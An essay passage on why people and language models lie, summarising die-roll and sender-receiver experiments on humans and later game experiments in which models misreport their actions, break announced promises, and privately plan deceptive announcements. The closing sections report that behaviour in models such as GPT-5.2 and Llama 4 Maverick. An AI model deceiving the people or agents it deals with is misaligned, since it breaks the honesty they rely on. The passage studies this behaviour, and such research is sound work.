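Receivers followed the message 78 per cent of the time, so a sender who cared only about money should have lied in every version of the experiment. But lying fell by more than half when the receiver's loss from a lie rose from $1 to $10 and the sender's gain stayed the same. When the sender's gain rose to $10 as well, lying tripled.

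The last column shows that many people who would take the larger share openly would not lie to get it, so kindness alone does not explain why people told the truth. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later pointed out that the figures could fit a population in which about half of people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. Some of the truthful senders may have been trying to deceive. In a similar game, Matthias Sutter found senders who told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

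*Lies in Disguise* (2013), by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, tested whether people lie when only the experimenters lose money, rather than another participant as in Gneezy's experiment. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the number, so nobody could prove that any of them had lied. Reports from 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Someone who cared only about money would therefore have reported a 5 whatever the die showed.

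Of the 389 students in the main version, 35 per cent reported a 5, about twice as many as would have rolled one. But 6.4 per cent reported a 6 and were paid nothing. About a sixth of the students would have rolled a 6, so this suggests that some 39 per cent would have told the truth whatever they rolled. About a fifth seem to have lied as much as they could. Others lied by less, and 27 per cent of all the students reported a 4.

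Later studies found much the same. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The amount at stake, which ranged from a few cents to around $50, made little difference.

People can be much less scrupulous about promises. Most of the students who promised to cooperate in Charness's version of the farmers' game broke their word, perhaps because they felt an empty promise did little harm when hardly anyone believed it.

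### Why people leave the money

Irrationality is the least convincing explanation for why people gave up money in the die-roll experiment. The task is very easy, and a student who rolls a 2 and reports a 4 has clearly noticed that lying pays. Confusion might account for a few of the students who reported a 6, but it can hardly explain why 39 per cent of the students were honest.

Some students may also report truthfully because they would feel guilty about lying. If a student would feel worse about a false report than about losing five francs, truthfully reporting the 6 is the better choice for that student, at least according to hedonists. The experimenter can see how much money the student gives up but can't see the guilt the student avoids.

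But an equal dislike of all lies can't explain the false 4s, because someone who has decided to lie might as well claim the whole five francs. Perhaps larger lies feel worse, or perhaps people care what the experimenter thinks and expect a 4 to look more honest than a 5.

Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018). Participants drew a random number and could report any number, with higher reports earning more money. The experimenters could check the draws afterwards in one version but not in another. The most common lie was to claim the highest number, but there were more partial lies when the experimenters couldn't check. Checking should have made no difference if partial liars only wanted to keep their lies small, but it should have reduced partial lying if they wanted to look honest, because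 a small lie looks no better than a large one to somebody who knows the truth. Partial lying was also more common when the highest number was less likely to be drawn, which made claiming it look more suspicious.

So both conscience and a wish to look honest seem to matter, and Abeler and colleagues concluded the same from new experiments. The wish to look honest is puzzling if reputation matters only for future trade, because the participants had no trade with the experimenter to protect. They may have been following a habit that serves them well elsewhere, much as Kavka thought a prudent person would follow a rule. They may also have disliked the thought of a stranger taking them for liars, and valued avoiding it for its own sake.

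The experiments can't show whether any of this is egoism, because a student who reports the 6 to avoid feeling guilty does the same thing as one who cares about honesty for its own sake. The experiments also don't show that a person with neither motive would have a reason to give up the five francs. If anything, they suggest that Hume's knave could profit from lying. Suppose sellers were like the Zurich students, with 39 per cent always honest and the rest willing to call a faulty machine sound. In the earlier example, where half of all machines are sound, buyers keep buying as long as at least a third of sellers are honest, so all of the knave's lies would work.

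### Language models playing for points

Guilt and embarrassment complicate experiments on people. Experiments on language models might avoid this, but they have a different problem because someone else has to give the models their goals.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, asked whether models would misreport their own choices without being told to deceive. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and tested 18 models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and two versions of Qwen 3. In each trial, a model chose one of two actions and then wrote a message in its own words to another player, who had not yet chosen. A trial counted as a misreport if the message named the action the model had not taken. Each model completed 144 trials in each of five conditions.

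In the main condition the players' interests were opposed, so that a model could score only by getting the other player to guess wrong. A false message might therefore help. The other conditions each changed one thing:

- When every outcome was worth zero points, 11 of the 18 models misreported significantly less often.
- When the other player had already chosen before the message arrived, 11 models misreported less often.
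- When the prompt included the reminder that lying is morally wrong, eight models misreported less often.
- When the players could both get their best result by cooperating, as in the stag hunt, only four models misreported less often.

The change in the order of moves is perhaps the most informative of these changes, because it made the lie useless but left the points the same. A model that mixed up its actions and messages at random would not have reacted to it.

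In the stag hunt, a model announced the cooperative action and took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the opposite in only 66. The result looks like a failure to understand the incentives, but this imbalance is evidence against that explanation. Aumann had worried about the more common kind of misreport, in which a cautious hunter says "stag" and hunts rabbits.

Models that did better on separate reasoning tests also tended to adjust their misreporting more to the situation. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. The version of Qwen 3 trained to reason at length misreported far more in the competitive game than the ordinary version. Taylor and Bergen stress that this evidence is only correlational, since reasoning models also differ from others in how much training they have had.

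Even the most deceptive models misreported only about half the time in the competitive game. This may reflect strategy rather than restraint. A listener who expects a player to lie every time can work out the truth as easily as if the player were always honest, so the player's best policy is to make the message uninformative. Taylor and Bergen mention this explanation but think it would need much stronger evidence.

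The moral reminder is harder to reconcile with egoism. It changed nobody's score, so it should not have affected an agent that cared only about points. It eliminated misreporting by GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported at a fairly high rate. The models were trained to follow instructions and may have treated the reminder as one. A person might respond to it because it makes a lie feel worse, but it would be rash to assume the same of the models.

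### Broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises instead of reports. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its "mini" and "nano" versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model read the rules of a game for three to five players, the other players' announcements, and the announcement it had supposedly made itself, then chose an action in private. The chosen action differed from the announced one in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

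The total combines very different acts. In one of the six games, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers, and anyone who leaves the volunteering to others gains $1. If two players have promised to volunteer, one of them can drop out and gain $1 without harming anyone. In another game, five diners split a bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive dish, which the others help pay for. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without making the group worse off, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time. When it could gain only by making the group worse off, or had that among its options, the figure was 38.4 per cent.

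An egoist would treat these cases alike if the gain were the same. Some of the models may have given weight to the other players, but some also made mistakes. The models missed profitable deviations mostly in a game that required arithmetic, and when they could deviate in a way that hurt both themselves and the group, they did so 19.3 per cent of the time.

It is also doubtful that these broken promises involve insincerity. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never said anything they didn't mean. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In more than half of their cases, most of the models did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5-mini did not even mention the announcement in 83 per cent of its cases. Written reasoning can leave out things that affect a model's choice, but this evidence suggests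 that many of the models were just picking the action that looked best and ignoring the promise.

In the master's thesis *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) let models make their own promises. Five copies of the same model played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each copy privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, and then acted. The table shows how often the action differed from the announcement.

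| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Volunteering | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Paying into a common fund | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Project limited by the laziest member | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

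These cases come much closer to lying. In 99.9 per cent of the cases where GPT-5.2 broke its word over the restaurant bill, its private plan had already described the deception. But GPT-5.2 was prompted separately for a planned action and a planned announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Not every broken promise was a lie, either, since only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken promises about whether to volunteer were planned. In the rest, it apparently changed course after the others' announcements.

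Repetition sometimes made the models more honest. In the restaurant-bill scenario, every copy of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word in the first round, but 6 per cent did in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent did in each later round. GPT-5.2 broke its word at least 90 per cent of the time in all ten rounds.

When Shi mixed these two models in one group, both started by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. A false promise no longer gained anything, because the other players were ordering the expensive dish whatever anyone said. Nobody had become more cooperative, and everyone still earned $2 a round instead of the $3 they would have earned if all had ordered the cheap dish.

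Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to, and it earned less as a result. A single copy playing with four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of $0.02 a round, while they earned $2.62. It did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing all their promises. Crawford's model of credulous and sophisticated players predicts this sort of outcome.

### Goals that come from a prompt

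Shi and colleagues told each model in their experiment, "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." The models in Taylor and Bergen's games also played for points. A model has no use for points or imaginary dollars outside the game, so it is more like an employee negotiating for a company than a seller who keeps the profit. Such an employee may bluff skilfully without being selfish. Taylor and Bergen do not claim that the models have intentions or goals of their own. The experiments show that many models can tell when a false message would serve a goal, and that they often send one without being asked to deceive.

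A perfect egoist's honesty would vary with the payoffs, so the wide variation between games does not show that the models have no settled aim. Better evidence about their aims comes from changes that keep the payoffs the same, like the moral reminder, or from changing the goal itself.

Shi had four copies of GPT-5.4 gather the food and water a settlement needed to survive. The copies could message one another about what they had found. Each received a one-sentence goal, either to keep the settlement alive or to end up with the most resources. The prompt contained no payoff table and did not mention deception. Over 50 runs with each goal, Shi classed 28.7 per cent of the cooperative copies' messages and 21.7 per cent of the competitive copies' messages as deceptive.

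The cooperative figure probably overstates lying, because a true message counted as a fabrication if the sender was only passing on what another copy had reported. The competitive copies also sent less than half as many messages as the cooperative ones. They planned to deceive in 25 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the cooperative copies, but in 93 per cent of the turns when they planned to deceive, they sent no deceptive message and mostly kept what they knew to themselves. An agent that wants to hoard food can get most of the benefit of lying by staying silent, without saying anything that others could later prove false.

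These models date from 2023 to spring 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. The correlation with reasoning ability that Taylor and Bergen found suggests newer models may be better at recognising when a lie would benefit them, but it doesn't show how often they would lie. Developers also train their models to be honest, and models of similar ability behaved very differently in these experiments.
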